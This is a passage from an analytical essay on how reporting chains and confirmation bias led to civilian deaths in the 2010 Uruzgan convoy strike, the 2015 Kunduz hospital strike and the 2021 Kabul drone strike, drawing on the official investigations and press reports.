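Children came up again at 07:38, when the pilot passed on a count of 21 military-aged males, no women and two possible children. The air controller asked whether these were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed they were about twelve, and the pilot reported "early teens". The screeners then agreed to "adolescents" and reduced the number to one. The air controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous", though the reports of children had not mentioned a weapon. He later told McHale that a military-aged male could be as young as 13. Two of the dead were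 boys aged three and four, according to an account reposted in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015).

The count of "no females" was also much less reliable than it sounded. The sensor operator chose to follow the lead pickup, which had men crowded into its open back. The women and children were inside the other two vehicles, which were mostly out of the picture while the convoy was moving, so much of the footage showed the same men again. The crew also argued on and off for over two hours about whether one vehicle was a Chevrolet, a Suzuki, a Jeep or a Ford. If the video was too poor to settle that, it could not rule out women behind the windows.

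### Rifles and prayers

At 05:29 the sensor operator noticed cold patches on the men's chests in the infrared picture. The pilot said that insurgents wrapped their weapons in their clothes to prevent identification. The pilot was treating the failure to see a rifle as suspicious, just as seeing one would have been. But if seeing a rifle would have made it more likely that the men were insurgents, looking for one and not finding it should have made that at least slightly less likely.

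A few minutes later the crew and the screeners thought they saw a rifle, and this time the pilot kept the qualifier, reporting a "possible rifle". Reports further along the chain dropped it. At 05:36 the Kandahar log recorded the commander as reporting positive identification of 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons". After taking off at 06:30, the lieutenant leading the helicopters said on the radio that he was responding to trucks with "heavy weapons" and 35 to 50 Taliban. The Predator crew had not identified any heavy weapons. Geographical Imaginations traces the only earlier mention of them to a report about fighters south of Khod, which the commander sent before anyone had seen the convoy.

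The pilot first told McHale that the crew had seen long cylindrical objects about 200 times, then that they had seen about 30 weapons, and finally that the screeners had made only one or two definite calls. McHale counted three positively identified weapons in more than three and a half hours, and these may have been one rifle seen three times. Holder reports that the passengers had no weapons.

The request for helicopters changed in a similar way. The commander asked for aircraft as a precaution, using an unofficial Special Forces term, "AirTIC". By the time the request reached the helicopter base, it had become a "TIC", short for "troops in contact", meaning soldiers are already exchanging fire. One pilot believed the team was "about to get rolled".

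At 06:17 the travellers stopped and got out for the dawn prayer. One of the Predator crew said of the Taliban, "that's what they do", and another expected "something nefarious" to follow. The lead screener was also suspicious, because she had learned in training that fighters pray before an attack. But devout Muslims pray at dawn whatever they plan to do afterwards, so the prayer was almost no evidence that these men were fighters. Some of the men also kept watch during stops, as anyone crossing Taliban territory had good reason to do, but the Americans read this as the behaviour of a military force.

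### Driving the wrong way

By 06:40 the vehicles were heading west along a ridge instead of south towards Khod. The sensor operator put this down to "the way the road makes them go". Soon afterwards two F-15 jets flew over. The commander, who had asked for helicopters, was furious because he believed the noise had alerted the convoy and made it turn. The transcript does not support this, because the crew reported the westward course a minute before relaying that the jets were still four minutes away.

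At 07:08 the air controller said that the vehicles were either "trying to flank us", meaning circling to attack from the side, or continuing west to avoid a fight. Under both explanations the passengers were fighters. When McHale's team asked him whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, he said it could have "travelled north".

In Florida, the lead screener was following the route on a digital map and saw that the vehicles had passed every road they could have used to turn back and attack. She typed that they seemed to be leaving the area. The Predator's mission intelligence coordinator, who handled the crew's typed messages, replied that they might be flanking. She wrote again that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking", blue meaning friendly. He answered that the jets had spooked them. She did not know that nobody had passed her view on to the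 air controller. At 07:19 the coordinator told the crew that the convoy might have "called it off", but not that the screeners thought it was leaving. The pilot asked whether the vehicles were turning south, and the coordinator said they were.

The pilot later defended the flanking theory as "the most conservative call" because it protected the troops on the ground. One of McHale's officers, a former brigade commander, took a conservative call to mean holding fire. People could therefore use "conservative" to justify either firing or holding fire, depending on whose safety they had in mind.

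The convoy then broke down for about 45 minutes. It had been five to six kilometres from the troops when the gunship found it, and the pilot put it about 11 kilometres away at 07:21. The Kandahar staff measured 12.8 kilometres after eight o'clock, and McHale's team put the distance at 15 kilometres when the attack took place. Holder gives both 12 and 21 kilometres. By all these figures, the supposed attackers ended up at least twice as far from their target as when they started.

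### The last hour

A captain three weeks into the job was running the Kandahar command post. All three of his senior officers were asleep, and he saw no need to wake them. His log had no entries for two hours after 05:36.

The day shift took over at 07:35. The new duty captain thought the passengers were probably hostile, but he could see they were driving away, and he fetched a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan asked how far away the vehicles were and looked at the video. He saw no sign of a hostile act or hostile intent, and told McHale that a few rifles proved nothing in a country where everybody had one. He took the reports of children more seriously because the picture was so poor that anyone who looked like a child on it must have been quite young. He recommended a show of force instead of a strike.

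Meanwhile Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the headquarters at Bagram, had walked into his operations room and asked, "Have we dropped?" At 08:20 he telephoned Kandahar, and the call convinced the battalion commander there, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, that Benton wanted a strike. Benton believed the convoy was still approaching Khod. He was not sure whether his staff had told him the distance when they woke him, but he assumed the vehicles had come closer since. He had not checked a map and had missed the direction marker on the video.

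Petit relaxed when his staff told him the real distance. Another unit offered Apache helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, without firing if possible, and he accepted.

The ground commander knew nothing of this. To reach him, staff in Kandahar usually had to send a typed message to Nevada, where the pilot would radio the air controller, and the commander would then switch on a satellite phone. Meanwhile, he had intercepted another call for fighters to assemble, women and children were leaving nearby villages, and he could hear gunfire to the south. He then received an intelligence report that a northern group was about to join a second force. He took the northern group to be the convoy and concluded that the Taliban were encircling him.

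The commander cleared the helicopters to attack at 08:43. He said he had warned Kandahar about 15 minutes earlier. The duty captain said that Kandahar would have stopped the strike if it had known. Nobody can check either statement, because the surviving record of the commander's reports before the strike ends at 06:50.

The helicopters opened fire at about 08:46. Their crews stopped after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. Women were reported at the scene within six minutes, and children within 25. The coordinator in Nevada said, "Screener said there weren't any women earlier."

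### Findings and punishments

McHale found that the Predator crew had reported inaccurately and ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless. He also found that the command posts had failed to give the ground commander the analysis he needed, and that the commander did not properly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. Many of those involved had used "positive identification" to mean spotting a weapon, when the rules required a judgement about the whole target. McHale concluded that the strike broke neither the law of war nor the rules of engagement, but went against the intent of a 2009 directive by General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan, to reduce civilian deaths from air attacks. He also criticised commanders for waiting almost 12 hours to report the likely civilian casualties.

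McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. McHale was running an Army inquiry and could not recommend punishing an Air Force crew, so McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate. The Air Force concluded that the pilot had "acted responsibly" by reporting positions and leaving the ground commander to judge what the movement meant. That defence is hard to accept, because the pilot had described the movement as "tactical" from his first report and the commander made his judgement without the screener's opposing view.

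U.S. Forces Afghanistan announced tougher training scenarios, standard terminology and a mobile team to train and test command posts. McHale also wanted to ban the term "military-aged male" because it had come to imply hostility. McChrystal agreed, over the objections of Special Forces officers, but a journalist found the term still in use in 2013. A 2012 Army handbook used the strike as a lesson and warned that words like "flanking" can lead to unfounded assumptions about intent.

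The Air Force was training about 2,000 more intelligence analysts by the end of 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011). A shortage of analysts was not the problem in this case, since the Florida unit had doubled every position during the night. The extra screeners saw the same narrow picture and depended on the same crew to pass on their messages.

### The dispute over the cause

McHale based his case against the Predator crew on their own words. One of his investigators found 19 passages in the transcript in which the crew leaned towards confirming the target, and 13 in which they altered the screeners' assessments. A video analyst in Florida complained that the crew's "desire to engage targets" got in the way. The crew's squadron commander replied that this was private talk, that the pilot had kept it out of his radio reports, and that the air controller was already "leaning extremely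 far forward" when the Predator arrived. He was right about the air controller, who had called for the destruction of the vehicles and everyone with them by 05:12. But in his radio reports, the pilot weakened the first report of children and left out the screener's objection to the flanking theory.

The best evidence for a failure of command comes from Kandahar after the change of shift. Within about an hour, people who had just started watching the same video decided against an immediate strike. They had a map, a lawyer and time to talk, all of which the command post could have provided at 05:30. Their testimony needs some caution because they gave it after learning who had died, and Cowan told McHale that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat throughout. However, the staff measured the distance before the attack.

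Holder thinks the deeper fault lies in a method of judging whether a target meets the conditions for an attack without establishing who the people are. The crew and the air controller needed weapons, adult men and threatening movement, and they described what they saw in terms that met all three conditions. Between 07:38 and 07:40 nothing changed on the ground, but "children" became "adolescents" and then potential fighters. McHale criticised the pilot for softening the screeners' reports, yet he called the air controller, who had asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers, "the most mature voice on the radio". Holder takes this as a sign that the Army saw such reasoning as normal, though he accepts that a single case cannot show how common it is.

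Holder's argument explains the conversation between Nevada and Khod better than it explains the night as a whole. The same rules stopped the ground commander from attacking at 05:22. Cowan, who had not spent the night looking for grounds to engage, was willing to answer no and used the rules to argue against a strike.

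## Kunduz, October 2015: a hospital that matched a description

In the Afghan city of Kunduz, a ground commander and the crew of an AC-130U gunship agreed to attack a building without realising that each meant a different one. The commander meant a compound that the Taliban had occupied, but the crew was looking at a hospital about 400 metres away that belonged to the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières, or MSF). In Uruzgan five years earlier, the ground commander and the drone crew had been talking about the same vehicles. The gunship fired on the hospital for about half an hour early on 3 October 2015, killing 42 people, 14 of them MSF staff, according to MSF.

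General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, brought in three generals from outside the country to investigate. Their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses and gathered over 3,000 pages of documents, much of it classified, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, released with a redacted version of the report in April 2016.

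### How the crew came to be looking at a field

The Taliban had captured Kunduz on 28 September, and US Special Forces had been fighting beside Afghan troops for days to retake it. According to Campbell (2015), in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, the Afghans planned to clear a former headquarters of the National Directorate of Security, the Afghan intelligence agency, on the night of 2 October. They believed insurgents were holding the building and asked for US air support. The US ground force commander agreed. He stayed at a police compound from which he could see neither the headquarters nor the hospital, so he relied on what the Afghans told him.

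The gunship took off more than an hour early because the crew understood that troops were already under fire. They left without the usual briefing and without the list of protected sites in Kunduz, which would have shown them the hospital.

The crew might have been able to fill that gap in the air, but an electronic system on the aircraft then failed. They still had voice radio but could no longer transmit video or exchange emails and typed messages, so their headquarters at Bagram could not send them the missing material or see the building they were looking at.

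Near Kunduz, the gunship crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles from the area. The move was sensible, but the gunship's targeting equipment was less accurate at that distance. The air controller on the ground read out the correct coordinates of the intelligence headquarters, but when the crew entered them, the sensor pointed at an open field more than 300 metres from the building.

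Until then the errors had put nobody in danger. The crew could see that something was wrong, since nobody had asked for an attack on a field. They looked around the field for a building that matched the air controller's description of the target, when they might have moved closer and tried again or asked another aircraft to check the position. According to transcripts in the released report, he described an outer wall, several buildings inside it, and an arched main gate. The hospital was the closest large building to the field.

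Afghan soldiers gave the description to the American commander, and the air controller relayed it to the crew. Only the Afghans knew the place. With each handoff, the description kept the building's general shape but lost details that someone who had stood outside could have added, such as what was across the street.

### Why the match was weak evidence

U.S. Central Command concluded that the hospital "generally matched the general physical description" of the target. Many other places in an Afghan city would also match, since walled compounds are common there. The way the crew found the match was a larger problem.

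Suppose that the crew can see twenty compounds around the field, that the real target is not among them, and that one ordinary compound in ten would fit the description by chance. The probability that the crew finds at least one match is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If the target is among the compounds, the crew is sure to find a match. The likelihood ratio for finding one is therefore about 1 ÷ 0.88, or 1.1. The crew would probably have found a match even if the target were elsewhere, so finding one should barely change their minds.

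Now suppose the coordinates had worked and had put the sensor on one building, which then turned out to have the wall and the gate. A wrong building would match only one time in ten, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The same description is much stronger evidence when used to check a building that something else has already singled out than when used to choose one.

If three buildings in view fit the description and only one is the target, a crew that checks them in random order and stops at the first match will stop at the target only a third of the time. The actual search began at the field, where a faulty sensor had pointed, so it favoured whichever matching building stood nearest. The hospital's position and its fit with the description were therefore not independent evidence, although the crew could easily have felt that they had two separate reasons for choosing it.

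Once the crew had settled on the hospital, they applied information about the real target to it. They reported nine people moving about in the compound. The air controller replied that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the people there were therefore hostile. His information may have been correct for the building he had in mind, but it did not apply to the people the crew were watching. The crew still took it to mean that those people were lawful targets.

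### When the sensor pointed at the right building

The gunship later returned to its original orbit, and its equipment became accurate again. The same coordinates now pointed the sensor at the intelligence headquarters. Campbell cited this as one of the signs that contradicted the identification, and said the crew remained fixated on the physical description and did not rely on the coordinates.

The crew now had two candidate buildings, and the coordinates pointed to the new one. But after talking with the ground force commander and the air controller, the crew turned the weapons back to the building they had seen first, according to U.S. Central Command.

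This was probably the best chance anyone had to prevent the attack. Asking the ground team was the right instinct, but the team could not see either building and could only repeat a description that fit both, so its answer could not establish which one was the target. If the crew had instead read back the position of the building under their camera, the air controller could have compared it with the position he had given them and found a difference of hundreds of metres.

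The coordinates had earlier led the crew to a field because of the aircraft's distance, which was no longer a problem. The crew understandably still distrusted the coordinates after that failure, but they seem not to have questioned their own visual match in the same way. They had made that match from far away, at night, as a substitute for equipment that was now working.

### The no-strike list

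MSF had done what a hospital can do to get on the no-strike list. In its review of the attack, MSF (2015) recorded that it had again sent the hospital's position to the US Department of Defense, the US army in Kabul and Afghan ministries on 29 September, the day after the Taliban took the city. The US investigators confirmed that the position was correct and that staff had entered it properly in the no-strike database. The records were much better in that respect than those behind the February 2026 strike on a school at Minab in Iran, which a target database listed as a military building.

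The crew had no ready access to the no-strike list in flight. About one minute before firing, they told headquarters at Bagram that they were about to engage and gave the coordinates of the building in front of them, which were the hospital's. Campbell said that staff there had access to the list and knew the hospital's position, but did not realise that the coordinates matched.

He gave two reasons: the headquarters had no video or electronic messages from the aircraft, and its staff believed the troops on the ground needed immediate protection. The second reason is ordinary time pressure. The first explains less than it seems to, because video would have shown Bagram what the crew already saw, a large building inside a wall. The useful information was a set of coordinates, which Bagram had already received by voice.

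Comparing a position with a list requires no judgement about gates or how people in a courtyard behave. It also does not require anyone to doubt the crew, so it is especially valuable when everyone is sure. The check at Kunduz was weak because a voice message one minute before the first shot gave the staff almost no time to look anything up, and the crew did not have to wait for an answer. They could take silence from Bagram as consent, even if nobody there had looked.

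### Half an hour of firing

The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. and fired 211 shells. At 2:19 MSF began telephoning US officials to say its hospital was under attack. There was fighting all around Kunduz, and the officials did not at first know who was firing at the hospital. The message passed through several levels of command before it reached the ground force commander, who had to work out that the hospital MSF was calling about was the Taliban compound in his own reports. According to U.S. Central Command, he halted the strike at about 2:38. Central Command judged the steps that several people took before then inadequate. But Campbell had said in November that the aircraft had already stopped firing when headquarters and the commander understood the mistake. If he was right, the calls did not shorten the attack.

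MSF says the strikes lasted longer, ending between 3:00 and 3:15. Its telephone log records a text message at 2:52 from the NATO mission in Kabul, whose sender still did not know what had happened. The log is good evidence of how slowly the warning travelled but weaker evidence of when the shelling stopped, because people inside a burning hospital could not time the last round as reliably as the aircraft's instruments could.

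The two sides also disagree about what the crew could have seen. U.S. Central Command reported that the building had no internationally recognised symbol, such as a red cross or red crescent, readily visible from the air at night. MSF said the hospital had two of the charity's flags on its roof and was one of the few buildings in the city with its lights on. Both accounts can be true, since MSF's flag is not one of the protective emblems and a cloth flag may not show up on a night sensor. The lights count more against the crew's judgment, because insurgents who expect an air attack are unlikely to keep a building fully lit. Campbell said the crew also saw no hostile activity at the hospital.

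### Findings and punishments

The investigators concluded that nobody in the aircraft or on the ground knew the target was a hospital. Campbell called the attack a "tragic, but avoidable accident caused primarily by human error" and said that those who requested the strike and those who carried it out had not taken appropriate measures to verify that the building was a legitimate military target. The wider findings also included fatigue, poor procedures and equipment failures.

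Campbell concluded that some personnel involved in the Kunduz strike had broken both the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, whereas the inquiries after Uruzgan and Kabul found no violation of the law of war. He did not consider these failures a war crime, a term U.S. Central Command said is typically reserved for intentional acts.

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. Campbell dealt with 12 of them in Afghanistan. The measures included suspension, removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. He referred five people who had returned to the United States, including an officer he had already removed from command, to General Joseph Votel, then head of U.S. Special Operations Command. All five received written reprimands or admonishments, and boards reviewed whether three of the aircrew should keep their flight certification. Nobody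 faced a criminal trial. The senior commanders cited the lack of intent and the equipment failures as reasons for using only administrative measures, and Carter (2016) supported them in *Statement by Secretary of Defense Ash Carter on the Kunduz Investigation Report*.

### MSF's objections

Some public reports after the attack suggested that the presence of Taliban patients might justify it. MSF confirmed that its 105 patients that night included wounded fighters from both sides. It said that wounded combatants are patients under international law, that nobody had broken its ban on weapons, and that its staff had been in full control of the hospital. The US findings do not contradict this, and the US explanation, that the crew had the wrong building, never depended on fighters using the hospital.

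MSF had reason to wonder whether that explanation was complete. Its review records that on 1 October, two days before the attack, a US government official in Washington asked whether large numbers of Taliban were "holed up" in the hospital. The question does not show that the official's concern reached the gunship, and the failures of equipment and procedure are enough to explain the attack.

The charity's legal objection is stronger. In its response to the 2016 report, MSF argued that an attack can be a grave breach of the laws of war whether or not anyone intended to hit a hospital, and that administrative penalties were out of proportion to the deaths. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) also noted that the Pentagon's emphasis on intent conflicts with some interpretations of international law. Lawyers who hold those interpretations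 think recklessness can be enough. On that reading, liability depends on whether the crew and the commander knew they were taking a serious risk of hitting civilians. The crew had seen their coordinates lead to a field and then to a different building, which is at least a reason to ask whether they knew. But if they sincerely believed they had resolved the discrepancy, they may have been careless rather than reckless.

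MSF also said that human error alone could not explain the attack and repeated its call for an independent investigation, according to PBS's *Human error led to U.S. forces striking Afghan hospital*. The charity wanted the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body under the Geneva Conventions' first protocol, to investigate, which would have required the consent of the United States and Afghanistan. The US military replied that its three generals came from outside the Afghan command and had full access to classified information, which a foreign commission would have struggled to get. But they reported to Campbell, whose headquarters had been part of the chain. When the redacted report came out in April 2016, MSF had still received no reply to its request.

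## Kabul, August 2021: eight hours following one car

A strike cell with up to six drones followed Zemari Ahmadi's car through Kabul for eight hours on 29 August 2021. The gunship crew at Kunduz, by contrast, had a broken data link and gave their headquarters one minute's notice. Ahmadi was 43 and worked for Nutrition and Education International (NEI), a food charity based in California. Its founder, Steven Kwon, recalls that Ahmadi joined as a handyman in 2006. On the day he died, Ahmadi drove colleagues to work, ran errands with them and went home.

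### The compound and the Corolla

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport, where US forces were evacuating people before leaving the country. Commanders expected more attacks. In the 36 hours before the strike, they received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, General McKenzie said in the briefing published by U.S. Central Command. Most came from intercepted signals and some from human sources. The threats included rockets, suicide vests and car bombs. Some of the intelligence matched drone footage of the city, and some conflicted with it.

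Intelligence repeatedly indicated that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla. Separate intelligence placed ISIS-K planners at a particular compound. The strike cell, based in Qatar according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, put the compound under heavy surveillance, and at 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there.

The make of car did almost nothing to distinguish a bomber from anyone else. Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan, and Just Security notes that they often appear in threat reports from Kabul. The case against Ahmadi therefore rested on the stop at the compound, which McKenzie confirmed was why his forces had selected the car. The stop was weaker evidence than it looked, because anyone who watches a house in Kabul for long enough will probably see a white Corolla pull up.

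It is also unclear whether the compound was the right one. McKenzie said it was "very definitely" associated with ISIS-K, because rockets flew from it towards the airport less than 24 hours later. But later in the same briefing he said the rockets came from "near" the compound and from other places close to the car's route. A launch near a house is weak evidence of who uses it. Just Security cites New York Times reporting that the military still did not know where the ISIS-K building was. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, told reporters that US forces had never tracked the Corolla they should have been looking for, according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*.

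### The same day from the air and from the car

McKenzie gave the strike cell's timeline, and reporters later reconstructed Ahmadi's day from the accounts of people who knew him. ABC 17 News reported the recollections of a colleague who rode in the car, and The Strategist's *Fighting assumptions* (2021) retells the Ahmadi family's account of the end of the day. The witnesses' times are less precise than the drones', so some of the matches below between the two timelines are approximate.

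| Time | What the strike cell saw or believed | What Ahmadi was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Two men get out at the suspected compound and take a bag from a third man | Apparently collecting a laptop bag from his boss |
| 9:05 | Another man gets in, carrying a bag | Giving a colleague a lift |
| 9:35 | Three men enter a building in a second compound | Arriving at the NEI office with a takeaway breakfast |
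| 11:19 to 11:22 | Three men unload bags and jugs, then drive away | Leaving to ask the Taliban for permission to distribute food |
| 12:11 to 1:27 | At least two men get out at an office building | Probably visiting a Taliban security station |
| 2:00 to 3:47 | Back at the second compound, men load the boot with supposed explosives | At the NEI office, loading containers of water |
| 4:11 to 4:39 | Three passengers get out, one by one | Dropping off colleagues |
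| 4:51 | The car backs into a compound three kilometres from the airport, and a man approaches it | Arriving home, where his cousin is in the courtyard |
| 4:53 | The missile hits the car | Children have come out to meet him |

### How the first stop shaped the later readings

The strike cell believed that the airport bomber had carried his explosives in a computer bag, so analysts became more confident in their target when they saw a similar bag change hands. Said later confirmed that "it was a computer bag" (Manila Bulletin, 2021). Office workers carry such bags every day, which might lead a bomber to choose one but also makes seeing one poor evidence of a bomb. At any other house in Kabul, a man collecting a laptop bag before nine in the morning would have looked like he was going to work.

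At about the time the men unloaded the jugs, the cell learned of a report that an ISIS-K leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The report matched the drone footage, but dozens of reports were coming in and Ahmadi was making stops all day, so at least one report was likely to match one of his stops by chance. In Uruzgan, the ground commander had similarly matched intercepted Taliban messages to a convoy's movements.

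Ahmadi took the water home because the supply at his house was unreliable. Lambert (2021), in *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, reports that analysts saw heavy, jug-like objects going into the car and feared they were bomb-making materials. The analysts also misjudged a package, according to the New York Times's account of the military's first investigation, quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*. The men handled the load carefully, which seemed to point to explosives, though people are careful with anything heavy that might spill. The strike cell's own timeline recorded men taking jugs out of the car at this building in the morning and putting containers into it there in the afternoon, which hinted that they were refilling them.

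The man who walked up to the car at the end was probably Ahmadi's cousin Naser, a 30-year-old former contractor for the US military. The strike cell assessed him as a co-conspirator, which made him a second target. According to Just Security's reading of the first accounts, it did so because of his association with Ahmadi, the driver it had already misidentified. It is unclear whether anyone checked further.

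McKenzie said that as you watch a target through the day, "you begin to build probabilities", and that the "cumulative force" of the evidence led to the decision. But the bag, the jugs and the man in the courtyard looked sinister mainly because of the stop at 8:52, so the cell was in effect counting that stop several times rather than adding separate evidence of a bomb. Each observation would have had a likelihood ratio close to one for someone who had not seen where the car began its day. In the briefing that Stars and Stripes (2021) covered, Said similarly noted that the same intelligence could support the suspicion or "you can also interpret it as benign".

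Some of what the cell saw should have counted against a bomb. National Review's *The Stunning Lack of Accountability for the Botched U.S. Drone Strike* (2021) argues that attackers do not drive a loaded car bomb around and then return to base, and that an armed force that believed a car held a bomb would not hold its fire to gather intelligence. After 3:47 the cell thought the boot was full of explosives, yet the car spent the next hour dropping men off around the city. The argument is not conclusive, since a bomber might also drop off his accomplices before an attack, and the cell did not know that the last compound was the driver's home. But dropping off passengers in the late afternoon is at least as typical of the end of a working day.

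### Two minutes in the courtyard

The car had not visited Ahmadi's house earlier in the timeline, so the cell had eight hours to study the car but only about two minutes to see who was around it when it parked. The cell reported two adult men, one inside the car and one outside.

The family said that Ahmadi sounded his horn and one of his sons ran out. Ahmadi let him drive the car into the driveway while the other children came to watch. The missile killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. The Center for Civilians in Conflict gives the children's ages as 16, 10, 7, 6, 3, 3 and 2.

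The cell feared that the car could reach the airport within moments, but it tried to limit the harm. McKenzie said it fired when it did because the car was stationary, and it set the single Hellfire missile to detonate inside the vehicle. These precautions were better suited to protecting bystanders on a road than children standing beside the car.

Said's investigators found a child in video from about two minutes before launch. He said the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer had to be looking to notice. According to Just Security, Said later told the New York Times that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before launch. He thought the children would have been easy to miss then too. His explanation is plausible for someone watching video under pressure, but it also means that the cell's failure to see children was very weak evidence that there were none. The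 cell still became convinced that there were no children in the compound, even though the building was a house in a residential part of the city.

CIA analysts reportedly did see signs of children, but they were working in a different place from the strike cell and their warning arrived too late. The Strategist adds that the analysts warned that children might be inside the car. Because of classification, Said was vague about this episode, but his recommendation on sharing information seems to respond to it. Mick Mulroy, a former CIA officer with no first-hand knowledge of the case, told KVIA that if the agency's job was to look for reasons not to strike, it needed a way to affect the launch.

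### The fireball

The explosion was much larger than a Hellfire should produce, and US officials took this as proof that the car had carried a bomb. On the day of the strike, Central Command's spokesman said that "significant secondary explosions" showed there had been a substantial amount of explosive material. Three days later General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still said it was reasonable to conclude from the secondary explosions that the vehicle had held explosives, in remarks quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Why no one was punished for fatally flawed US airstrike*. *US military investigating Kabul drone strike* (Martinez and Seyler, 2021) reports that the military was still reviewing the strike in mid-September, after the New York Times had published interviews that cast doubt on this account.

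Explosives would have caused a large fireball, but so would a fuel tank or a gas cylinder, and many homes have one. Civilian experts who spoke to the Washington Post and the New York Times looked for traces that would distinguish a bomb from burning fuel. They found leaves still on nearby trees and the surrounding structures intact, and concluded that the missile had caused the only significant explosion.

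McKenzie eventually accepted that the most likely cause was gas from a propane tank immediately behind the car, though his analysts could not rule out a small amount of explosive. The initial investigation's finding was also much weaker than Milley's conclusion. McKenzie disclosed that it had found only a "possible to probable" presence of something that fed the fire, and that the car's own petrol tank was one of the candidates.

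The fireball came too late to affect the decision to fire, but it helped sustain the belief that the car had carried a bomb, even after the first reports of dead civilians. Central Command suggested that explosives in the car might have caused additional casualties. Under this explanation, the supposed bomber was partly to blame for the deaths, and the deaths were further evidence of a bomb.

### What the two investigations found

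Central Command began its AR 15-6 investigation within a day of the strike, and McKenzie presented the results on 17 September. He apologised and said Ahmadi was unlikely to have had any link to ISIS-K. The New York Times later obtained 66 partly redacted pages of the file through a freedom of information request. According to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, six of nine witnesses said they had learned very soon afterwards that the strike might have killed civilians. One said this was about 20 minutes after the strike. Another heard after about 25 minutes that civilians had been "masked", or hidden from view, in the courtyard. Within three hours, analysts believed three children were dead.

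Central Command's spokesman said the same day that there were "no indications at this time" of civilian casualties. McKenzie pointed out that his command had acknowledged the possibility about six hours after the strike. But on 1 September Milley called the strike "righteous" and did not mention that analysts had already concluded children were dead. Hina Shamsi, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Ahmadi's family, accused the Pentagon of keeping up false allegations about the victims for 19 days while officials knew that children had probably died.

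Her charge combines knowing about the children with knowing that the target was wrong. Officials could have learned about the children within hours and still believed that Ahmadi was a bomber, since a strike on a real bomber can also kill children. The witness statements are strong evidence that the military knew early about the likely deaths, but much weaker evidence that anyone knew the target was wrong. Said found no sign that officials had twisted information.

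Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin ordered the second inquiry, which Said led from outside the strike team's chain of command. His team held 29 interviews and reconstructed the events without relying on the earlier reviews, according to the Department of Defense summary. It found that the people involved had sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat, mainly because of how they interpreted intelligence and the car's movements. They had also misjudged who was in the target area. Said found no violation of law and judged the use of the self-defence rules understandable.

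Said made three recommendations. Strike cells should adopt procedures against confirmation bias, and Just Security reports that he proposed red-teaming. He wanted people in the cell to ask of each observation "what else could it be?", which would have been useful when the containers went into the boot. Everyone involved in a strike, including supporting teams elsewhere, should share more of what they know during the operation. The military should also review how it checks for civilians before it fires.

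### Whether time was the problem

McKenzie told reporters that the strike was not rushed and also that his forces had no time to develop a pattern of life. Said relied on the second explanation, stressing that he had weeks to go through data that the cell had to absorb in hours. Frank Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, also called the lack of time "a major factor" on 20 September. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that was the day before he appointed Said to investigate.

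Several days of surveillance would probably have shown the same man driving from the same house to the same office and back. This is the best argument for blaming the error on too little time, but it assumes that somebody would have concluded that he was innocent. If Ahmadi often stopped at his boss's house in the morning, a team convinced that the house belonged to ISIS-K would have logged repeated visits to a terrorist base. The cell had already had many chances to reconsider over eight hours, and it became more certain each time.

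Other errors had little to do with how long the drones watched. The car was parked at the NEI office for a total of three hours and 34 minutes, nearly half of the time the drones followed it. The strike cell did not know that the building was the office of a US aid organisation. It could have found out by checking a list or making a telephone call, but not by watching more video of the building. Knowing this would have given the cell an ordinary reason for the passengers and the bags, though it would not have cleared Ahmadi by itself, since an attacker could also work for a charity.

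Watching for longer would not have revealed what the liquid was either, because a container of water looks the same from above even after a week of watching. Someone on the ground might have got closer, but McKenzie said that neither US forces nor any proxy had left the airport to help with this strike. But in the courtyard, even a few more minutes could have made the children easier to see or allowed the CIA's warning to get through.

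The deadline also came partly from the identification. The threat to the airport was real, and rockets followed the next day. But the cell had to act on this car at 4:53 only because it believed the car held a bomb, and officials have made public no independent intelligence that Ahmadi's car was about to be used in an attack. A team that doubted the identification would have felt less hurried and had more time to test it.

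Watching Ahmadi for longer would also have kept the drones above him from being used to search for a Corolla that really was carrying a bomb, if there was one. McKenzie said his forces tracked many other people but none as closely, because their resources were limited and "we thought this was a good lead".

### An honest mistake and a flawed method

Said called the strike "an honest mistake". When he asked people why they made each decision, they always gave him a logical answer. He also asked reporters to imagine that the threat had been real and the cell had done nothing. In that case, he said, "We might be investigating them today". That risk was serious, because another bomb at the airport could have killed many more people than the missile did, and a commander cannot wait for proof that would come only when the bomb exploded.

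But logical answers show only that each step followed from the one before. If the compound was the wrong one, or Ahmadi's stop there was innocent, people could reason sensibly from it and still kill the wrong man. Said also looked for information the cell should have had and told reporters there was "not much of that that would have made a difference". The identity of the NEI office and the CIA's sighting both seem to be exceptions. His classified report may explain why he discounted them.

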